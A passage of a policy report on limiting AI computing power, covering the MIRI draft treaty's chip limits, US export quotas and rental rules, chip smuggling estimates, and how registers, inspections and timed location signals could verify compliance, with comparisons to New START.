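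The memory clause could affect these businesses sooner. Rahman expects it to spare film-rendering studios, because their graphics cards use a different kind of memory from data-centre chips. But the draft's definition uses only the term "accelerator memory", which might include both kinds. If it does, 41 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each would exceed the limit. MIRI could fix this by naming the type of memory in the definition, as it did when it announced the change.

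Consumer hardware also improves. Rahman cites an estimate that the computing speed a dollar buys has been growing by 37% a year. At that rate, capacity that cost $500,000 in 2025 would cost about $100,000 in 2030, and more people would reach the limit without trying to build anything dangerous. Part of the draft's response is to slow this improvement by restricting research into more efficient AI chips, which would also burden consumers.

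### Who would hold the power

A system that tracks chips, approves training runs and interviews researchers would give governments new means of control. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse it, and suggest safeguards such as narrow legal powers and transparency. They mainly argue that continuing without an agreement is more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world.

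This reply depends on a scenario that MIRI itself considers unlikely, because MIRI expects that nobody could control a superintelligence built with current methods. The risk of extinction is a stronger reason to accept new government powers for people who share that view. If someone doubts that superintelligence is near, they would see definite drawbacks to these powers and only a speculative benefit.

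The reply also doesn't address the balance of power between countries. The earlier version of the draft gave every member state a vote in a general conference and created a 15-member council with ten elected seats. The November 2025 version replaced this with a council that initially has two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. Scher and colleagues argue that the change reflects where AI development happens and keeps decisions fast. But other states would have to accept limits that the United States and China could change without them, and states that refused to join could not own large clusters at all.

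### Better algorithms

Even a perfectly enforced limit would weaken as researchers learned to train equally capable models with less computation. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lowest rate, work that initially took 16 H100s would take about five after one year and less than one after three years. At the highest rate, it would take less than one within the first year.

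The same range makes it hard to know what MIRI's ban would allow in late 2026. Scher and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, as near the state of the art in August 2025. If efficiency has tripled since then, a new model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would be about as capable as DeepSeek-V3. If it has improved sixtyfold, the new model would match one trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the earlier efficiency, which is close to the estimate for GPT-5. Covenant-72B, trained in 2026 with about half of MIRI's limit, was much weaker, roughly equal to a model that Meta released in 2023. But it was an experiment in training over the internet, so a well-equipped laboratory could probably do better with the same computation.

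Scher and colleagues respond by proposing to restrict the research itself, which is the most controversial part of the draft. Governments would prohibit work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, and would check compliance partly by interviewing researchers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that without these restrictions governments would eventually have to monitor home computers.

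Training methods would probably keep improving despite the restrictions. Rahman, after corresponding with members of Scher's team, assumes that they would still become 50% more efficient each year under the agreement. At that rate, the limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to less than one within seven years to give the same protection. MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades. A single breakthrough could shorten the seven years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

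Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts could regularly lower the thresholds, using tests that show when a model reaches a known level of ability with less computation than before. The MIRI draft would let the head of its technical body lower a limit immediately for 30 days, but the United States and China would then both have to approve the change. A lower limit would be much harder to enforce than to write into the agreement, because a limit of one or two chips would apply to many small owners.

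A limit of 16 H100s would also not stop people from running a dangerous model that had already leaked. According to Barnett, the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte of memory, which fits within the 1,280 gigabytes that the draft lets anyone keep unmonitored.

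## National quotas on AI chips in export law

No government has adopted anything like the MIRI draft, but the United States has put rules on the quantity of AI chips into its export law. These rules restrict what companies can sell abroad and don't count the chips that other countries make for themselves. The most ambitious was the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have given most countries a quota. The quantity rules in force in December 2026 are narrower and mainly concern China.

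### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the rule in the last week of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) took effect on 13 January 2025 but gave companies until 15 May to comply. It extended licensing for advanced AI chips to the whole world and divided countries into three groups, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists:

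- The first group was the United States and 18 partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Their companies could usually get chips without a licence.
- The middle group was every country not in the other two, including India, Brazil, Poland and Saudi Arabia. Each of these had a quota.
- The last group was Macau and 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. The bureau would normally refuse them a licence.

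The quota for each middle-group country was 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), counted from the start of 2025 to the end of 2027. Like the MIRI draft's capacity limit, TPP multiplies a chip's speed (here in trillions of operations per second) by the number of bits, so an H100 has a TPP of 989 × 16 = 15,824. The quota was therefore

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 H100s.

A country could double its quota to about 99,800 by giving Washington certain assurances. The bureau would normally approve licences until a country reached its quota, and refuse them after that.

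Small orders and chips that arrived before 2025 didn't count towards the quota. Any buyer outside the embargoed group could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) without a licence, so 30 unconnected buyers could together import more in one year than their country's whole three-year quota. Buyers had to order directly, not through a distributor, which might have made front companies easier to notice.

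Large data-centre companies could also avoid the quota by passing a security review. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that chips for these companies would not count against the host country's allocation. A reviewed company from the first group could put up to 7% of its AI computing power in any one middle-group country, and up to 25% in all of them together. If it had a million H100s, it could put 70,000 in Malaysia without using Malaysia's quota. Because the quota applied to unreviewed buyers, the total number of chips in a country could be far higher than its quota.

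A fixed quota would also have become outdated quickly. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, by the time the quota expired, it would have been about a fifteenth as large relative to quarterly sales. In the third quarter of 2026, the chipmaker Broadcom alone shipped Google AI chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, 40 times one country's quota.

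The Trump administration announced in May 2025, just before the compliance date, that it would not enforce the rule. Industry and American allies had protested against the rule, which split the European Union by putting ten members in the first group and 17 in the middle one. The bureau argued that the rule would burden companies with new requirements and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* notes that the bureau promised a formal repeal and a replacement. The quotas remained in law, unenforced, until the repeal in November 2026, 18 months after the announcement.

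### A cap on sales to China

The next quantity rule applied to China, where the Diffusion Rule would have blocked chip exports outright. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, in return for a 25% surcharge. The H200 is as fast as an H100 but has nearly twice the memory.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed US export law on 15 January. The bureau now reviews applications to export chips to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal, if the chips are below 21,000 TPP (about 1.3 H100s) and have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

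The volume limit caps the total processing performance (TPP) of each product shipped to China and Macau at 50% of the TPP of the same product that US customers have received since it went on sale. *BIS Reverses Course*, by the data-centre services company Introl, estimates that China could buy about 900,000 chips, which would imply US sales of about 1.8 million. Those 900,000 chips would be 18 times the quota the Diffusion Rule gave to India or Poland.

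A ratio doesn't become outdated the way a fixed number does, but this one applies to each product separately, so a buyer could add the allowance for an AMD chip to the allowance for the H200. Each allowance also depends on American demand for the same chip. As American buyers move to newer models, US sales of the H200 will level off and the Chinese allowance will stop growing.

Export sales also must not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them, and an independent American laboratory has to test a sample from every shipment. The Chinese buyer can't be a military user and has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

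The Chinese government also influences how many chips arrive. White House adviser David Sacks said that China was rejecting the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). By mid-March, Chinese regulators had given approvals and Nvidia was planning to restart production for Chinese customers, according to IFP, a Washington think tank.

### The draft that counted chips

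Meanwhile, the Commerce Department was drafting a wider replacement for the Diffusion Rule. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported on 6 March that companies would need American permission for virtually all exports of AI chips. Under the tiers TrendForce, a market research firm, describes, orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would get a fairly simple review. If one company wanted to own more than 200,000 in one country, that country's government would have to take part, make security commitments and invest in American AI infrastructure.

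The draft defined its tiers by the number of chips of one model, so they would have needed rewriting with each new generation. A GB300 is roughly two and a half times as fast as an H100 at 16-bit precision, so the upper tier was equivalent to about 500,000 H100s. The department withdrew the draft on 13 March without explanation, as Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported.

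### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips that it was not allowed to buy. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that export rules did not cover computing power sold over the internet. If a company in Shanghai trained a model on chips in Malaysia, this did not count as an export to China, because the chips stayed in Malaysia.

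This made export quotas a poor guide to how much computation a country could use. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are commercially available to rent. Chinese companies rent only some of these, but even a small share would be large compared with a quota of 50,000.

The House of Representatives passed a bill on the problem, the Remote Access Security Act, in January 2026. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access*, expected the bill to bring cloud companies much more scrutiny over their foreign customers. The bureau then issued a new rule, which took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule's main terms.

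An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 758 H100s) to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. Data centres that are networked to work as one count together towards the threshold. Those already above it have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the bureau sees a risk of diversion, but exempts qualifying American companies there.

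At 40% of their rated speed, 758 H100s would take almost 13 months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so the threshold blocks large training runs at a single site. It is less effective against a company that rents 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators, which appears to be legal. Such a company would struggle to train one large model across all the rented chips, but it could easily run copies of a finished model on them.

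The rule also concerns data centres outside the United States. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes the House bill as an attempt to bring some foreign use of computers inside the United States under export law. The November rule seems not to cover such use.

These are the main quantities and where they stood in early December 2026:

| Measure | Quantity | H100-equivalents | Status |
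|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule quota | 790 million TPP per middle-group country | 49,900 | Formally repealed in November 2026 |
| Global permit draft | 1,000 and 200,000 GB300s | About 2,500 and 500,000 | Withdrawn in March 2026 |
| China sales rule | 50% of US sales of the same product | Perhaps 900,000 for the H200 | In force since January 2026 |
| Remote-access rule | 12 million TPP per data centre or linked group | 758 | In force since November 2026 |

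### How many chips smugglers have moved

The most thorough estimate comes from Epoch AI, which added up the diverted or missing chips in indictments and investigative reporting and found nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Because much smuggling goes unnoticed, Epoch also estimated the total. Its median estimate is 660,000, and it is 90% confident that the total lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

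The 300,000 traceable chips equal about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, which implies roughly 1.2 million chips from those sources. Smuggled chips would then make up about a fifth of China's computing power at the low end of the range, a third at the median and more than half at the high end.

For an earlier estimate, CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Among sellers who gave their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and card listings about 400, which implied around 100,000 H100s on offer in total. Sellers can exaggerate, and two may advertise the same chips, so CNAS calls these data patchy and likely unreliable. Combining them with other evidence, it estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about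 140,000.

Customs records provide a check that doesn't depend on sellers or prosecutors. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* treats the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. That sum would buy nearly 100,000 H100s at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each. Two countries' records of the same trade often differ for innocent reasons, such as classifying goods differently, but this gap is large for a single product and route.

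### Where the controls failed

In most of the known cases, smugglers bought the chips openly and then lied about where they were going:

- In Singapore, prosecutors charged three men with fraud in early 2025. They had allegedly misled suppliers about who would use servers worth about $390 million, which went on to Malaysia.
- In Florida, an indictment unsealed in November 2025 described a company called Janford Realtor that dealt in no property. Prosecutors accused its owners and their partners of sending 400 older Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia.
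- In Texas, prosecutors unsealed a case in December 2025 over H100 and H200 chips worth $160 million, on the day Trump announced legal H200 sales to China, as Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift* points out. The group allegedly used straw buyers and relabelled the chips with the name of an invented brand.
- In New York, prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro in March 2026, including a co-founder. The indictment alleges that they sold $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia, sent many of them on to China and set up dummy servers for auditors to find.

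The cases differ greatly in size. Assuming $31,000 per chip, the Texas case involved about 5,000 H100s, less than 1% of Epoch's median estimate. The New York case could involve more than ten times as many. If a few very large buyers account for most of the smuggling, close checks on those buyers would help more than stricter rules for everyone.

Smugglers used shell companies to get through the first sale, but the failure to track resales was more serious. Once a server reached a warehouse in Malaysia or Singapore, American officials had little idea where it went next. One proposed remedy is to build location checks into chips. The law didn't cover remote rental, so people could use chips that way without smuggling them.

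Investigators may also have missed chances to stop diversion. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats are seeking records of an investigation in Singapore involving Nvidia, and that lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled it.

The total number of chips that leak matters more for a quota than any single case. The median of 660,000 is about 13 times the Diffusion Rule's quota for a middle-group country, and nearly three-quarters of Introl's figure for legal H200 sales to China. A limit on legal sales would still reduce China's total, but the government couldn't claim to know that total to within a few hundred thousand chips.

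These figures also support the Diffusion Rule's use of quotas for transit countries such as Malaysia. Chips worth $3 billion would have used up Malaysia's basic quota twice over, so the quota could have limited the number of chips available to smugglers if they depended on licensed imports. The exemptions for small orders would have weakened that effect, since a smuggler could have set up 30 small buyers.

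Legal sales make the remaining smuggling harder to spot. When the bureau refused export licences by default, an H200 in a Chinese data centre was strong evidence of a crime. Now it may be one of several hundred thousand sold legally, and an investigator would need its serial number and sales record to tell whether it was smuggled.

### Whether quotas slow rivals or help other suppliers

Supporters of quotas argue that the United States and its partners control the supply of a technology with military uses and should decide who gets it. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cited cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and warned against moving the technology offshore. It also said the world's AI should run "on American rails". Quotas give the United States leverage to achieve this, because a government that wants more chips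 has a reason to accept American security standards.

Chinese computing power seems to have stayed small. Epoch's figures imply that China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, or less than a tenth of the world total. Export controls are probably a large part of the reason, although American companies have also spent more.

Opponents reply that buyers who can't get American chips will buy from a competitor, and that those sales will fund the competitor's research. The bureau now accepts part of this argument. When it opened H200 sales to China, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Countries in the middle group also complain that a foreign government could stall their data centres whenever it liked. Capacity's *Washington* (2026) describes the March draft as a possible threat to digital sovereignty,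 and a government worried about this may prefer a slower chip from a supplier that sets fewer conditions.

For now there are few such suppliers. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Chinese chipmakers are held back by unreliable software and by restrictions on chipmaking equipment, which make large-scale production expensive. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for at least the next few years. The smuggling is also evidence for this, since buyers would be unlikely to take legal risks for chips they could easily replace.

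Chip quotas depend on the separate controls on chipmaking equipment. If those controls fail, or China learns to do without the equipment, a quota will mostly hurt American sellers. China's initial reluctance to accept the H200 suggests that its government wants to replace American chips whether or not Washington sells them. If so, generous quotas would delay that replacement but not prevent it.

Another argument against the H200 sales concerns supply. In March 2026, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, expected the company to sell at least $1 trillion of its two newest chip families through 2027 and still fall short of demand. IFP argues that Chinese orders further strain the same supply chain. The rule forbids sales that delay American orders, but officials would find it hard to prove that a factory filling a Chinese order could have made something else.

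### A quota set by one country

National quotas like these are much easier to create than a limit that binds all parties. A single government can write one in months and prosecute companies that break it, but it can drop the quota just as quickly. Between January 2025 and November 2026, the United States adopted a worldwide quota, stopped enforcing it, opened sales to China, withdrew a second worldwide scheme and restricted chip rentals. A foreign government that had made commitments in early 2025 in return for a larger quota would have been getting nothing for them by June of that year.

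An American quota also gives China a reason to build chip factories and little reason to help American investigators, since every chip it makes or smuggles is a gain. Under a shared limit, chips made in China would count too. China could still cheat, but it would have promised to report its stock and admit inspectors in return for a limit on American chips.

An American export quota doesn't limit the United States itself, and the China rule even lets China buy more of a chip when American customers buy more of it. That makes sense if the aim is to stay ahead of a rival. But an export quota does almost nothing to limit the total amount of computing power, which is MIRI's concern, because Nvidia can sell other customers any chips it doesn't ship to China.

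## Registering existing devices and tracking new ones

Under a shared limit, each country would have to tell the others what it has and let inspectors check. Article V of the MIRI draft describes how this would work for AI chips in clusters above the 16-chip limit. Most of its steps have precedents in nuclear treaties that worked for years. But those treaties covered hundreds or thousands of missiles, while a chip register would have to cover millions of chips.

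### From inventory to destruction

A government that joined the agreement would have 120 days to find every covered cluster on its territory, list the chips and bring them into declared facilities. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, while smaller clusters might have to move into these larger centres. Scher and colleagues want few enough sites for inspectors to monitor, and suggest that inspectors should be able to reach each one within 12 hours from an international airport.

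The deadline looks too short for moving the chips. Scher and colleagues think governments could locate large data centres in days or weeks, but they concede that moving chips could take longer because it may require new buildings. A new data centre usually takes more than a year to build. They also mention staggering the deadlines by size, with 10 days for sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, another 30 days for those with more than 10,000, and later deadlines for smaller sites. This would let inspectors work in stages, but it would give owners of small clusters longer to hide them.

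Each government would also submit a register within the 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, how they are connected, and their serial numbers where available.

Serial numbers stop an owner from showing inspectors the same chips at two sites. If every legal chip is on a register, finding one chip with an unlisted number also proves a violation, just as finding one mine does under a mine ban. The draft's exemption for small clusters removes part of this advantage.

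A government would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval from the agreement's technical body before moving chips. Inspectors could watch the move. For a shipment abroad, both governments would coordinate the route and handover. American export controls had no such check on resales, which is how servers disappeared from warehouses in Malaysia and Singapore.

A broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified its destruction. Otherwise an owner could report working chips as broken and sell them. Certification would take a lot of work, because AI chips typically last only a few years. If owners retired a fifth of 20 million chips each year, officials would have to certify about 11,000 a day.

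Inspectors could leave cameras and seals in place between visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. A seal on a server rack would show whether anyone had opened the rack. But technicians often open racks to replace failed parts, so seals would probably need more attention in a data centre than in a nuclear store.

A complete register would also be a list of targets. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in this, because chips in known places are easier to disable if a country breaks the agreement. In an earlier version of these notes, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI wrote "destroy" instead of "disable". The draft would allow less intrusive monitoring at sensitive sites, but a military that depends on its data centres might still refuse to reveal where they are.

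### What New START achieved

New START is the best recent example of a numerical limit with a full system of declarations and inspections. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Each bomber counted as one warhead, although it could carry 16 to 20. Both sides normally kept bomber weapons in storage, so inspectors would have found none on the aircraft to count.

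The treaty didn't cap spare missiles, but each one had a unique identifier and had to stay at a listed facility away from the launch sites. The MIRI draft similarly lets a country have any number of large chip clusters as long as the others know where they are.

| Step | MIRI draft | New START |
|---|---|---|
| First full declaration | Within 120 days | Within 45 days |
| Regular updates | Every 90 days | Every six months |
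| Identification | Serial numbers where available | A unique identifier on each missile and bomber |
| Notice of movement | 14 days, with approval needed | For example, 48 hours before a new solid-fuelled missile left Russia's Votkinsk factory |
| Inspection | Continuous monitoring on site | 18 short-notice visits a year by each side |
| Disposal | Supervised destruction and a certificate | Satellites and inspections confirmed it |

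Inspectors at a missile base chose one missile and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as inspectors could still count them. A similar compromise would work for chips, because an inspector can read a chip's serial number without seeing what it is computing.

The system worked well at first. The US State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) records that each side used all 18 of its inspections in 2011 and that the two sides had exchanged more than 2,300 notifications since the treaty took effect. An earlier treaty, START I, allowed 28 inspections, but these covered 70 sites in four countries, while New START's covered 35 sites in Russia. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, counts New START's 18 visits as equal to 28 because ten of them combined two older types of inspection.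 On that basis, inspections per site doubled, though counting each visit once gives an increase of about 29%.

Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed. The U.S. State Department (2025) reported that Russia had not allowed inspections since 2022 and had withheld notifications and data since February 2023, when it announced it was suspending the treaty. Russia said it would still respect the ceilings. For the treaty's last three years, the United States had to rely on satellites and other intelligence, without the data exchanges, to judge whether Russia kept that promise.

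New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep observing its ceilings for another year if the United States did the same, but Washington did not reply. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* reports that President Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" the day it expired, and that Russian officials said six days later that they would respect the ceilings as long as the United States did. Talks on a successor had still not begun in late September, according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026).

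In November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has consistently rejected three-way talks on nuclear reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the others'. Trump said he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good, but the declaration, which Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) reproduces, doesn't mention AI.

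New START therefore supports the technical side of the MIRI draft better than the political side. Two rivals can identify, declare and inspect a few thousand weapons for years, but either can end the inspections whenever it likes. Losing the data would also matter sooner for chips, because trucks could empty a data centre in weeks, while a list of missile silos remains useful for years since silos don't move.

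### Following new chips from the factory

Governments have a better chance of tracking new chips than old ones because very few companies can make them. Under Article VI of the draft, inspectors would follow each new AI chip from fabrication to installation in a declared data centre. Production would stop at any factory they couldn't monitor. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles set a precedent by letting American and Soviet inspectors stay at the gates of certain former missile factories for up to 13 years. They could weigh or sometimes X-ray vehicles large enough to carry a missile.

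Inspectors could take counts at several stages of the AI chip supply chain. Scher and colleagues describe most of that chain as it stood in 2025.

| Stage | Main suppliers | What inspectors could count |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML, the only maker | Machines and their locations |
| Fabrication of the processor | TSMC, with about 90% of the most advanced chips | Silicon wafers, and working processors from each |
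| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Stacks of memory |
| Packaging, which joins processor and memory | Mostly TSMC | Finished AI chips |

The stages of production provide a check on one another. An H100 uses five stacks of memory, so anyone secretly making 100,000 H100s would need 500,000 stacks. The sale would appear in the memory makers' records unless they falsified those too.

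A chipmaker could hide working processors by reporting them as defective. Factories throw away many processors that fail testing, and only the factory knows exactly how many. If it made ten million processors a year and reported a failure rate one percentage point too high, it could leave 100,000 working ones unregistered. Inspectors would need to watch the testing and destroy the rejects, and chipmakers would resist because failure rates are among their most valuable secrets.

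The supply chain has also become a little less concentrated. In 2025 most AI chips came from one family of TSMC production processes, which perhaps two or three plants could run. TSMC has since started making AI chips in Arizona, and Nvidia's newer designs use a more advanced process. There are probably still few enough plants to inspect. China is a bigger problem, since it makes AI chips without EUV machines, using older and much more common lithography equipment. A system that relied on watching ASML and TSMC would miss those chips, so China would have to let inspectors into its factories.

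Tracking new chips from the factory would cover most of the world's computing power within a year if sales keep growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, the rate Epoch AI has found since 2024. At that rate, next year's sales will be about one and a half times those of all previous years combined. Tracked chips would make up about 60% of everything ever sold after one year and 84% after two, though an agreement that slowed production would reduce these shares. Older, untracked chips would still be just as useful to anyone who had hidden them.

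### Timed signals

Once a chip leaves the factory, inspectors could visit it or use a remote check in which the chip reports its location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) compares the two methods. Governments could start visits immediately, but they would have to let foreign inspectors into their data centres. Remote checks would reveal only a chip's general location, but they depend on security features that current chips lack.

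The remote method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and it has to travel both ways, so

maximum distance ≈ 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds.

If a server in Singapore gets an answer from a chip in 5 milliseconds, the chip is no more than about 500 km away. Even if the signal had travelled at the full speed of light, the limit would be 750 km. China is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip must be outside China, provided that nobody else has its key.

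An owner can delay an answer but can't make it arrive before light could have carried it. The test can therefore prove that a chip is close to a server, but a slow answer proves almost nothing. Several servers in different places can narrow down the location, but not to a particular building. The test also may not show which country a chip is in. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so if network equipment slowed an answer there to 3 milliseconds, the chip could be in either country.

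The more serious weakness is that someone could extract the key from a chip in Shenzhen and copy it to a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur, which could then respond to location checks in the chip's place. MIRI notes that the security of current chips isn't designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from doing this. A smuggler with thousands of chips might give up if extracting each key took days of laboratory work, but a government that found a flaw common to all the chips could copy keys in bulk. Location checks are therefore more promising against smugglers than against a state that has signed a treaty and wants to cheat.

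Knowing a chip's location also doesn't show what it is doing or who is renting it. Most existing chips have no secure way to report their location. Scher and colleagues estimate that location verification strong enough to use against a state would take two to five years to develop, and that adding it to older chips might take one to two more years if governments already knew where the chips were.

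### Location checks in US law and products

In the United States, the main proposal is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025 to combat smuggling to China. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, examines the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. Timed signals are one option, but the department could choose periodic inspections instead. Rehman objects that "periodic" doesn't mean random or unannounced, so an owner might have time to remove anything incriminating before a visit. This is a fair criticism, and New START's inspections were at short notice to prevent the same problem.

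Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that the bill would also accept statements from companies. A rule that relied on these statements would verify nothing, because they are only further declarations.

The industry questions whether location checks would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could implement them. Foster has an interest in saying so, and he had nothing from Nvidia in writing, but Nvidia's own products partly support his claim. In December 2025 the company announced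 optional software that monitors fleets of chips and can estimate their location partly from how long they take to reply. This shows that the basic measurement works, although smugglers would not install the software.

The bill's prospects improved in December 2026. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Five days later, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which included new requirements for businesses to track their chips. Shepardson and Freifeld expected a House vote as early as that week in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026).

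Even if the bill passes, it will be a poor substitute for a treaty register, because the committee's version covers chips that leave the United States, not the millions already in American data centres, and China would have no access to the results.

### Why small drones would escape a register

Almost every step of Article V would fail for small drones. Inspectors know which factories can make an advanced AI chip, but anyone with a workbench can assemble a quadcopter from parts that also go into other products. Ukraine alone has hundreds of drone makers. Serial numbers are also less useful for drones, because a builder can replace the frame, motors and flight controller one by one, and it isn't obvious which part should bear the number.

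The timetable would also be too slow for drones. If an army uses each drone two weeks after delivery, its stock turns over about six times between 90-day updates. By the end of a 14-day notice period, most of the drones in the notice would be gone. Nobody could certify their destruction, because the wreckage would be scattered across a battlefield and an army could report any number as lost in combat. Timed signals would not work for drones that soldiers keep switched off in crates.

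Larger drones would probably be easier to register. Russia builds its Shahed-type drones mainly in a few big factories, and each drone needs an engine that is harder to obtain than a quadcopter motor. In peacetime, inspectors could count these drones at the factory gate, as American inspectors once counted missiles leaving Votkinsk. A drone register might therefore work for long-range models but fail for the short-range ones that armies use in the greatest numbers.

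### How many chips inspectors would have to check

Inspectors couldn't examine every chip on a register, so they would pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. If a fraction f of the listed chips is missing, the chance that n checks find at least one gap is about

1 − (1 − f)^n.

For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3 ÷ f. The table's last column assumes a register of 20 million chips, which is roughly the world's stock, counting each H100-equivalent as one chip.

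| Share missing | Checks for a 95% chance of finding a gap | Number missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 300 | 200,000 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 | 2,000 |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips that are missing and hardly at all on the total number of chips. Three thousand checks would work almost as well for 20 million chips as for 200,000, and a few teams could do that many in a year.

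Random checks can discourage large diversions, but they can't enforce a limit as low as the 16 chips that the MIRI draft allows at one unmonitored site. If 0.1% of a stock of 20 million chips were missing, that would be 20,000 chips, or 1,250 times the limit. To have a 95% chance of noticing that just 16 were missing, inspectors would have to check about 3.4 million chips, or one in six.

Honest mistakes make the results harder to interpret. Suppose 0.1% of entries are wrong because of typing errors and unrecorded repairs. In 3,000 checks, inspectors would find about three errors if nobody had cheated, and about six if someone had also diverted 20,000 chips. Even without cheating, they would find six or more errors about 8% of the time, so they could ask for an explanation but couldn't prove a violation from the sample alone.

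The formula also assumes that inspectors choose individual chips at random from the whole register. If they choose sites instead, a cheater can put the whole violation at one site. Under New START, inspectors could make 18 visits a year to 35 sites, which gave them at most a 51% chance of visiting any particular site. Inspectors would also have to test the chips they chose, in case some were fakes like the dummy servers alleged in the New York smuggling case.

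If every chip could answer a timed signal securely, inspectors could check the whole register every day instead of sampling it. But if 0.1% of 20 million registered chips failed to answer, inspectors would have to find out which of those 20,000 were broken or switched off and which had left the country.

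## Finding devices that were not declared

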